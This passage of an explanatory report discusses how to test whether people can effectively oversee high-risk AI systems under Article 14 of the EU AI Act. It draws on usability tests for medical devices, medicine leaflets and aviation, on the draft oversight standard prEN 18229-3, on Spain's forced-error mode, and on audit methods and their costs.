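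One requirement in Europe's certification rules for large aeroplanes, CS 25.1302, resembles Article 14 more closely. It requires cockpit equipment to behave predictably, let the crew intervene in a way that suits the task, and help them manage their own errors as far as practicable. This wording is about as vague as "effectively oversee". Manufacturers and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency make it concrete for each aircraft by agreeing how the manufacturer will demonstrate compliance, which often includes simulator sessions with pilots.

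### Do the tests predict errors in use?

Direct evidence on this is scarce. A good study would have to count the errors that people later made with many interfaces whose test results were known. But hospitals do not notice or report every use error, and nobody counts the patients who misread a leaflet at home. In the mammogram study described earlier, radiologists behaved quite differently in a test than in real screening, which is a reason for caution about any test in which participants know that someone is watching.

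Known failures give some indirect evidence of how well regulators test interfaces. Between 2005 and 2009, FDA received about 56,000 reports of adverse events with infusion pumps, which deliver fluids and drugs into the body, and manufacturers carried out 87 recalls. FDA blamed software faults, mechanical and electrical failures and confusing interfaces, including on-screen instructions that led people to program the wrong dose. These pumps were legally on the market, so regulators had let bad interfaces through. But most of the pumps predate FDA's current expectations about testing with users, so their failures are weaker evidence of how well today's tests work.

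The Boeing 737 MAX is more troubling because pilots did take part in simulator tests. Two of these aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. In both cases a faulty sensor caused the flight-control software to push the nose down repeatedly. Boeing had tested how pilots would react to such a movement, and assumed that they would quickly recognise and correct it. The US National Transportation Safety Board found in 2019 that Boeing had not simulated the sensor fault. The test pilots therefore never faced the shaking control column and the airspeed and altitude warnings that the fault set off in the two crashes.

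The same could happen with the insulin pump. A tester who only enters a wrong dose will find out whether doctors notice it when the screen shows no other warnings. A broken glucose sensor that causes a wrong dose might also trigger three alarms and a call from the patient. An assessor should therefore ask whether the test reproduced the cause of an error or only the resulting wrong number.

Package leaflets have also had problems, although less dramatic ones. *Medicinal products for human use* (European Parliament, 2017) records that the European Commission reported shortcomings in them in 2017, more than a decade after reader tests became compulsory. The Commission found that the language was often too complex and the layout not always easy to use, especially for older people and people with low literacy. One likely reason is that the tests don't check whether patients would consult the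 leaflet on their own. An interviewer asks about a missed dose while the participant is holding the leaflet, but a patient at home first has to think of looking at it. Similarly, officials may do well when a tester asks them about the aid system's manual but never open it at work.

The tests are still useful despite this record, because finding a misleading label before sale does some good even if nobody can say how many errors that prevented. But they support the claim "we looked for serious problems in these scenarios and fixed what we found" much better than the claim "officials will catch 90% of errors".

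### When the device itself is wrong

The first problem in applying these methods to AI oversight is the definition of use error. IEC defines it as something the user does or fails to do that leads to a different result from the one the manufacturer intended or the user expected, and excludes device malfunctions. Its hazard-related use scenarios also exclude device failures, unless a use error caused them.

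Article 14 is largely about what people do when the system is wrong. If a wrong dose counts as a malfunction, the pump's manufacturer could follow every step of the standard and never test whether doctors notice wrong doses. Treating such outputs as part of normal use makes more sense. A provider that publishes an error rate of 9.6% knows that some outputs will be wrong and relies on people to reject them. An official who accepts a wrong output has failed to do what the provider intended, which fits the definition of a use error. A standard for AI should make this explicit.

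Standards bodies are planning separate usability guidance for AI-enabled medical devices. BSI's *Guidance on the application of usability engineering to medical devices*, the British notice of a planned addition to the IEC series, says that these devices "present unique challenges for usability engineering". The addition will offer advice on use-related risks but contain no requirements. IEC's *Guidance on the application of usability engineering to medical devices* gives September 2026 as the date for a committee draft, so the final text is still some time away.

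### Where nobody agrees on the right answer

Leaflet testers write down the correct answers before the first interview, but for many decisions that affect fundamental rights, such as how much aid to award, nobody could do this.

Planting clear factual errors, such as an uncounted child, avoids the problem. For the amounts, a panel of experienced officials could assess each test file beforehand, and the tester could count as errors only the proposals that fall outside the range of their answers. NUREG-0711 similarly accepts expert judgement as a source of criteria. The panel might share a prejudice, though, and the test would then reward officials who share it.

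Discrimination that shows up only across many files needs a separate scenario, in which the official sees a month of results and has to notice the pattern. Leaflet tests and typical device tests include nothing similar. A simulated control-room shift is fairly close, because a fault may develop slowly across several displays.

Severity is also harder to rank. The device standard lets manufacturers leave the less severe scenarios out of the validation test. Doctors broadly agree that unconsciousness is worse than a headache, but a software company might class a wrong refusal as minor because the family can appeal, even though the family may be unable to pay its rent while it waits. If that rating stands, no one will test whether officials can catch wrong refusals, so people outside the company should have a say in the ratings.

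### Updates and varying outputs

A leaflet stays the same until the company prints a new one. The European Commission in principle requires a new consultation when a leaflet changes significantly, but lets companies rely on tests of similar leaflets where they can justify it. An AI model, however, can change while every label on the screen stays the same. Suppose an update stops the aid system from rating single parents too low but makes it misjudge families with self-employed parents. Officials who learned to check single parents' income will now check the wrong files, and the old validation test gives little evidence of how well they will do.

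Most providers could not repeat a test with 60 officials after every monthly update, but they can rerun the software's own accuracy tests each time and compare the errors with those in the last validation test. If the errors have become more frequent, harder to spot or different in kind, or if the screen presents them differently, the provider should test people again. If the update only made the system faster, the earlier result should still hold. People will disagree about the cases in between, just as they do about which changes to a leaflet are significant.

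Variation between outputs is easier to handle. If the system might give two officials different proposals for the same family, the tester can record one set of proposals and show it to every official. This does not work when the overseer questions the system in a conversation, because each conversation is different. Nuclear crew tests also vary, since the simulator responds to what each crew does. The testers fix the initial fault and the criteria for success, and let the crew choose its actions. Similarly, a tester of a conversational system could plant the same false income figure in every session and see which overseers act on it.

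### Pilots, officials and patients

Pilots and control-room operators are unusually uniform users because they hold licences, train regularly in simulators and follow detailed procedures. In a welfare office, a lawyer with twenty years' experience may work beside a temporary worker in their first week, and neither needs a licence to confirm an award. A simulator test with six well-trained crews would therefore be a poor model for testing interfaces used in such an office.

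Interface tests need not be limited to professionals, since the other two procedures, for medicine leaflets and medical devices, exist for much more varied people. Anyone may have to read a medicine leaflet, so the test deliberately includes readers who struggle with text. Surgeons, cleaners, parents and patients with poor eyesight may all handle medical devices. The FDA asks manufacturers to consider users' memory, literacy, emotional state and willingness to learn, as well as lighting and other conditions where they use the device. For educational materials about a medicine's risks, *User/readability testing* (2017), from Hungary's medicines regulator OGYÉI, likewise recommends considering users' environment and circumstances. The staff of a welfare office are a fairly narrow group compared with the readers of a leaflet.

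These regulators address variety among users by describing it and then recruiting test participants who reflect it. The provider of the aid system could treat experienced officials, new officials and temporary staff as three user groups. FDA's minimum of 15 participants per group would then mean 45 in total, which a company selling to regional governments can probably afford. If only the temporary staff confirm wrong awards, the provider can redesign the screen for them or exclude them from the declared context of use.

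The existing tests cover variation in the work itself less well. A leaflet interview lasts 45 minutes at most, and a typical device test not much longer, so participants are still fairly fresh at the end. Nuclear companies partly address this by running long scenarios and including fatigue among the conditions they sample. A provider could similarly place the planted errors near the end of a full working day, though this would not reproduce a year in which clicking "accept" was nearly always right.

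## What auditors and authorities can check

An assessor who wants to test an AI interface as thoroughly as regulators test medical devices needs written criteria to test it against. The closest candidate is prEN 18229-3, a draft European standard on human oversight that CEN and CENELEC's joint committee on AI is writing to support Article 14. The full draft costs at least €105.20, but DIN, the German standards institute, gives the draft's table of contents for free in *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026).

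### The draft standard on human oversight

The requirements fill about thirteen pages and start from the provider's risk scenarios. One heading is "reaction timeframe", presumably the time an overseer has to prevent harm. For the insulin pump, this might be the minutes before a dose reaches the patient, and for the aid system, the days before the first payment. Other headings cover overload, conflict and situations where real-time human intervention is technically infeasible. This suggests the committee has considered the objection that nobody can follow some AI agents as they act.

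The draft divides oversight measures into three categories. In the aid system, they might look like this:

- **Retrospective review:** a senior official checks a sample of last month's awards.
- **Alert-triggered intervention:** the system flags a family with no income record, and an official takes over the case.
- **Continuous monitoring:** someone watches the system's proposals as they come in.

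An official who approves every award, as in AESIA's version of the aid system, does not clearly fit any of these categories. The committee may treat such approval as continuous monitoring or cover it under another heading.

A separate clause covers measures that the provider leaves to the deployer, and one of its headings is "limitations on residual risk". If the clause limits how much risk a provider may pass on to the deployer, it would discourage providers from writing manuals full of precautions that no office can follow.

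The draft has separate headings for awareness of automation bias and for testing. The second is a welcome surprise, since Laux and Ruschemeier expected standards bodies to avoid empirical tests because of their cost. However, the section on testing is less than a page long, which is too short for a full test procedure unless it refers to another document that contains one.

The next clauses cover support for interpreting outputs, training material, and the functions an overseer needs to intervene. Disregarding an output, overriding it, reversing it and transitioning to a safe state each have their own heading. This should help auditors, who can check each function separately. The only heading that mentions an interface concerns remote biometric identification, and no heading mentions usability or comprehension.

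The draft's table of contents does not show how strict the draft is. Under "Testing for automation bias", the committee could require a trial with sixty representative overseers and a pass mark, or only recommend that providers consider testing. European standards use "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations, but the headings contain neither word. They also do not specify who takes part in a test, how many errors the tester plants or how many the overseers must catch. BSI's *AI trustworthiness framework* describes the draft as "not specific to any particular sector", so a single pass mark is unlikely.

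An annex will list the AI Act requirements that the standard covers. Providers should read it first, because the presumption of conformity applies only to those requirements.

### Where the drafts stand

DIN published the draft on 7 August 2026 and accepted comments until 7 October. No outcome was publicly visible by early December. If the outcome is positive, the standard can appear fairly soon, because CEN and CENELEC (2025) decided to skip the usual formal vote in such cases. They will then address the comments in the next version. The first version may therefore keep its vague test for automation bias, even if commenters have objected to it.

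A draft standard can also fail its enquiry. The draft on quality management did not win enough support in the enquiry that closed in January 2026, and it drew 1,288 comments, according to the European Trade Union Confederation's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026). European Parliament Research dates the standard's publication to October 2026, about nine months after the enquiry closed. A similar delay would move the oversight standard to the middle of 2027, a few months before Article 14 starts to apply to the aid system, and the Commission would still have to cite the standard in the Official Journal.

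The progress of the transparency part, prEN 18229-2, is less clear. StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* describes its scope in the same general terms, as requirements and guidance for organisations that put AI systems on the market or into service. Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg, listed it as under development in July, and it was still unpublished in October.

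The numbering can mislead readers of older guidance. Until early 2026, Part 1 covered logging, transparency and human oversight, and both AESIA and VDE's *Human oversight for high‑risk AI systems* (2026) direct readers there. Since at least May, Part 1 has covered only logging, as CEN and CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) shows.

Outsiders struggle to follow this work because ongoing standards projects are confidential and the drafts cost money. On 27 November 2026, the EU's ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to make the development of these standards more transparent (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). The families who apply for aid have an interest in what counts as an adequate test, but they are unlikely to buy the draft and comment on it.

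### Spain's forced-error mode

Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA, proposes a forced-error mode in its guide to human oversight. This mode makes the system produce some wrong outputs on purpose. The provider builds it, and the deployer runs it before the system goes live, and again later as training, to find out whether staff catch the errors. The mode uses realistic data and cases but runs only in a test environment, because a deliberate error in live operation could have real consequences.

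In AESIA's example for the aid system, the mode proposes a range that does not fit the family's income and needs. The official has to notice this, mark the proposal as wrong and enter the right range. In the pump example, the system proposes an unsuitable dose based on abnormal blood values. The pump example is the better test because it reproduces the cause of the error as well as the wrong dose.

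AESIA's optional forced-error mode is effectively a seeded-error test, but AESIA leaves out much of what is needed to interpret the result. It does not specify how many errors to plant, how many correct outputs to mix in or how many errors staff must catch. It also does not ask anyone to count the correct proposals that staff reject, so an official who objects to everything could appear vigilant.

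AESIA presents the exercise as a test of the staff's judgement and possible overconfidence, but the results could be just as useful for assessing the screen. Suppose ten officials each review the same ten planted errors. If nine of them miss an uncounted child, the screen probably makes the number of children hard to see. If one official misses seven errors and the others miss one each, that official probably needs more training. The provider can fix the screen only if it learns the results. AESIA does not ask deployers to share them, but an administration could agree to do so in its contract with the provider.

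Keeping the mode out of live operation also makes the test less realistic, because officials who know they are being tested will probably look harder. The radiology researchers avoided this problem by hiding known cases in ordinary work. An administration could do the same with invented families whose awards never reach the payment system. Read literally, AESIA's rule would exclude this, but the rule is meant to prevent real errors, and invented cases would carry little risk of one.

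AESIA's guide has only one short section on the quality of the interface itself, and nothing in it would help an auditor tell a good interface from a bad one. The section states that the provider supplies the interface, that both technical and non-technical staff must be able to use it, and that such interfaces are usually at an "embryonic" stage. For an example, it refers readers to the guide's advice on adapting language to the audience.

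AESIA also lists 32 documents that could help prove compliance. Nineteen are manuals, the rest describe requirements, governance or the level of autonomy, and none is a test result. Even for the forced-error mode, the suggested evidence is a manual that describes the function. A provider could therefore assemble them all before any official had used the screen.

AESIA expects deployers to run acceptance tests, so it does not regard paperwork alone as sufficient. Its guide dates from December 2025, and AESIA planned to revise it once the Act was amended. A revised list should include the results of at least one forced-error exercise, with the number of errors planted, the number caught and the number of false alarms.

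### Checklists and experiments

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, by Langer, Lazar and Baum, describes a range of approaches. At one end, an auditor works through a checklist derived from Article 14, which AESIA's list resembles. At the other, researchers watch overseers use the system for a set period and record whether they detect errors, intervene when necessary and correct bad decisions.

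A checklist takes few resources, and any auditor can use one. Langer, Lazar and Baum's sample items include whether a stop button exists and whether the overseer has received adequate training. Two auditors will agree on whether the button exists, but may well disagree on whether the training was adequate. Breaking the training item down into hours, topics and exam results would help, but the paper notes that someone could always add more items, such as the overseer's skills or the maximum length of a shift. Its main objection is that a provider can satisfy a checklist without making oversight effective.

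Experiments test effectiveness directly, but they require people who know how to design studies and interpret the results. A reliable conclusion may require several studies, and a result from one workplace may not hold in another. The three researchers suggest that requirements may need to be based on meta-analyses, which combine many studies. This would spread the effort, but results in this field vary so much that an average may be of little use in judging a particular aid system. Meta-analyses are therefore better suited to choosing which designs to try than to approving a finished one.

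Neither method solves the problem of missing ground truth. Fairness has several definitions, and a system cannot satisfy all of them at once. An experimenter has to choose one beforehand, but a checklist item such as "officials check awards for unfairness" leaves the choice to each official, and an auditor cannot see which definition the official chose.

It is easier to prevent providers from justifying a design after the fact, because Article 9 requires them to set their thresholds before testing and an auditor can ask for dated documents. The dates will show, for example, whether a provider chose its pass mark of 80% the week after officials scored 81% in testing.

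Langer, Lazar and Baum suggest adding an empirical test when a checklist does not give a clear enough result. This would save money, but it could miss dangerous interfaces. Suppose the aid system has a working stop button, trained officials and a warning about automation bias, but displays the family's income in a tab that nobody opens. The checklist would give a clear result, so no test would follow, and officials would still confirm wrong awards. It would be safer to choose the method according to the question, and to test people whenever the question is about what people do.

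*Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues, 2025) lists ways to verify each requirement and classifies them either as controls, such as documents and safeguards, or as tests. All seven of its methods for human oversight are controls, while five of the seven for technical robustness are tests. Yet one of the oversight methods is to assess whether operators "are able to supervise the AI system and intervene when necessary", which seems hard to establish without watching an operator try.

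### What each assessor can obtain

All assessors start from the technical documentation, whose contents Annex IV of the Act prescribes. It includes the instructions for use, the risk management system and the test reports, which the people responsible must date and sign. VDE points out that it must also contain an assessment of the human oversight measures, including the technical measures that help deployers interpret outputs. Annex IV requires only a basic description of the interface. A few screenshots might satisfy that, but they would not show what the interface does when a family's income record is missing.

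If a provider has tested its interface with officials, the report belongs in this file. If it has not, an assessor will notice, but the Act does not expressly require such a test, so the assessor has to decide whether the remaining evidence shows that people can effectively oversee the system.

A provider that assesses its own system under internal control has the best access to it. The provider can examine the code, look up complaints about early versions and recruit officials for a trial. However, it has less access to the offices where people use the system, and a commercial interest in a good result. Nobody else has to read its assessment before the system goes on sale, so a provider that never looks for missed errors can sign its declaration of conformity without knowing about them.

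Under Annex VII, a notified body may demand evidence or tests beyond those in the file, and it must carry out adequate tests itself if the provider's tests do not satisfy it. These powers also apply to AI in products such as the insulin pump. They cover all the requirements for high-risk systems, so they should allow the body to insist on a trial in which doctors face wrong doses. Such a request would not surprise a manufacturer that already has to run a validation test under medical-device law. No notified body examines the aid system, so its makers will not be asked for such a trial.

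The market surveillance authority usually becomes involved later. The provider must give it full access to the documentation and to the training and testing data. The authority can demand the source code only if it needs the code to assess conformity and other checks have proved insufficient. A test account would be much more useful than source code for judging an interface, and the authority's general power to obtain product samples should cover one. Deployers must also cooperate with the authority, so it could ask an administration to run the forced-error mode while an inspector watches.

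Bodies that protect fundamental rights can ask the authority to organise a test of the system "through technical means" if the documents are not enough to establish whether someone has broken the law. This wording fits running thousands of invented applications through the system to compare how it treats single parents and couples. It fits a trial with officials less well, although an equality body might need to know both whether the system is biased and whether officials correct the bias.

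Once people use the system, an authority can study their real decisions through its logs, but these are easy to misread. If officials accepted 9,900 of the aid system's last 10,000 proposals, that could mean either that the system is nearly always right or that nobody is checking the proposals.

To find out which, the authority can have experienced officials recheck some of the files for clear factual errors. In this invented case, they recheck all 100 rejected proposals and find that 80 really were wrong. They also recheck a random sample of 200 accepted proposals and find 6 wrong ones, or 3%. If that rate holds for all 9,900, officials accepted about 297 wrong proposals. The share of errors they caught is then:

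80 ÷ (80 + 297) ≈ 21%

With a sample of only 200, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 11% to 42%, but even 42% would be alarming. The calculation uses real errors at their real frequency, which no laboratory test can fully reproduce. However, it is possible only after families have received the wrong awards, and it does not show whether the screen, the training or the workload is to blame.

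### An audit of the aid system

An auditor of the aid system can settle some questions by reading, others by using the interface, and the rest only by observing officials.

| How to settle it | Question |
|---|---|
| Documents | Do the instructions contain every item in Article 13(3)? |
| Documents | Do they give the miss rate for single parents as well as the average? |
| Documents | Does the declared context of use specify experience, training and workload? |
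| Documents | Does every risk in the provider's analysis have an oversight measure, and is someone responsible for it? |
| Documents | Did the provider set its pass marks before it tested? |
| Inspection | Does the screen show the income figure behind the proposal, and flag a missing one? |
| Inspection | Does a label explain whether the range expresses uncertainty or a legal limit? |
| Inspection | Can an official enter an amount outside the range, or reopen a decision? |
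| Inspection | Does rejecting a proposal take many more steps than accepting it? |
| Inspection | Do existing payments continue when someone stops the system? |
| Testing people | Do officials interpret the range correctly? |
| Testing people | Do they catch wrong amounts without rejecting too many right ones? |
| Testing people | Do they notice when the system proposes low amounts for single parents all month? |
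| Testing people | Do the least experienced permitted users manage at the highest permitted workload? |

Checking the documents requires little more than careful reading, but even an accurate document may have no effect on how people work. For example, the instructions may set a daily limit of 40 applications per person in an office where everyone handles 80.

The auditor needs a test account and a set of prepared applications. One application might have no income record, another might include a newborn child, and a third might have a correct amount outside the proposed range. If a standard fixed these applications and the steps to follow, two auditors should get nearly the same results. Whether a label is "clear" should be tested with officials instead, because auditors would begin to disagree if they had to judge this themselves, just as usability experts disagree when they review the same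 screen.

Sometimes one feature needs all three kinds of check. The technical documentation shows that the aid system has a stop control. An auditor can press it in a test environment to confirm that new proposals stop and existing payments continue. Only a test with officials can show whether they can find the control and recognise when to use it. A provider that reports "stop function verified" may have done any of these checks, so the auditor should ask which.

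It makes sense to start with the documents and finish with people, because a failure in one of the cheaper checks can save the cost of a trial. If the amount field rejects anything outside the proposed range, the provider has to change the screen before inviting officials to test it. But an interface that passes every check in the first two groups still needs a test from the third.

A tester could answer most of the four questions about people in one working day, using realistic applications. The tester plants errors among correct proposals, records how officials handle each proposal, and asks them at the end what the range means. The monthly pattern needs a separate exercise, in which officials look at a summary of many awards.

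### Who pays

The provider pays for its own conformity assessment, including any fees of a notified body. The deployer pays for forced-error exercises, where most of the expense is staff time. The authority pays for its own investigations, but EU market surveillance law lets member states allow it to recover the cost of tests from a company whose product does not comply.

This rough estimate of the cost of a test uses invented prices. Suppose 45 officials each spend four hours in training and eight hours in the test. At €25 an hour, their 540 hours cost €13,500. Three experienced officials each spend a day preparing the correct answers, which adds €600. A specialist in user studies works for 25 days at €700 a day, which adds €17,500. The total is €31,600.

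If the provider sells the system to all 17 Spanish regions and spreads the cost of the trial evenly, each region pays about €1,900. If every region ran the same trial itself, they would spend more than €500,000 in total. It is therefore cheaper for the provider to run the main trial and for each region to run only a short forced-error exercise to check whether its own officials perform similarly. Regions with unusual working conditions would need to do more.

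A small company with one customer cannot spread the cost this way. Langer, Lazar and Baum worry that legal uncertainty already burdens small businesses without a compliance department the most, and a compulsory trial could add to that burden. But with a clear test, such a company would at least know what it has to pay for. Public authorities could reduce the cost by maintaining a shared set of test applications with agreed answers, if they kept some secret so that nobody could design a screen around them.

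### When to test again

The Act requires a new conformity assessment after a substantial modification. Broadly, this is a change that the provider did not plan in the original assessment and that affects compliance or alters the intended purpose. A provider that retrains the aid system every January, and included this plan in the original assessment, may not need a new one, even if the retrained system makes errors that officials have never seen. The provider must still monitor the system and keep its risk analysis up to date, so it cannot ignore the new errors.

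For people, the Act gives no retest date, and Langer, Lazar and Baum leave the question open. AESIA recommends paying special attention to the training and evaluation of staff whenever new data or a new version of the model arrives. The draft standard has a heading on reviewing oversight assignments, which may cover changes of staff. Until a standard settles the matter, a provider and an administration could agree on rules like these:

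| What happens | Who acts | What to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| The provider retrains the model | Provider | The accuracy tests, and the trial with officials if the errors differ |
| The provider changes how the screen shows income or amounts | Provider | The inspection and the relevant part of the trial |
| The administration replaces a team or raises its workload | Administration | The forced-error exercise under the new conditions |
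| Complaints or rechecked files reveal missed errors | Both | A test that reproduces those errors |
| Nothing changes for a year | Administration | A short forced-error exercise |

The administration and the provider have to tell each other about changes in the office and the model, respectively, so that both know when a test is due. The law does not require the yearly exercise, so holding it is a matter of judgement, but it would show whether officials still check proposals as carefully as they did in their first week.
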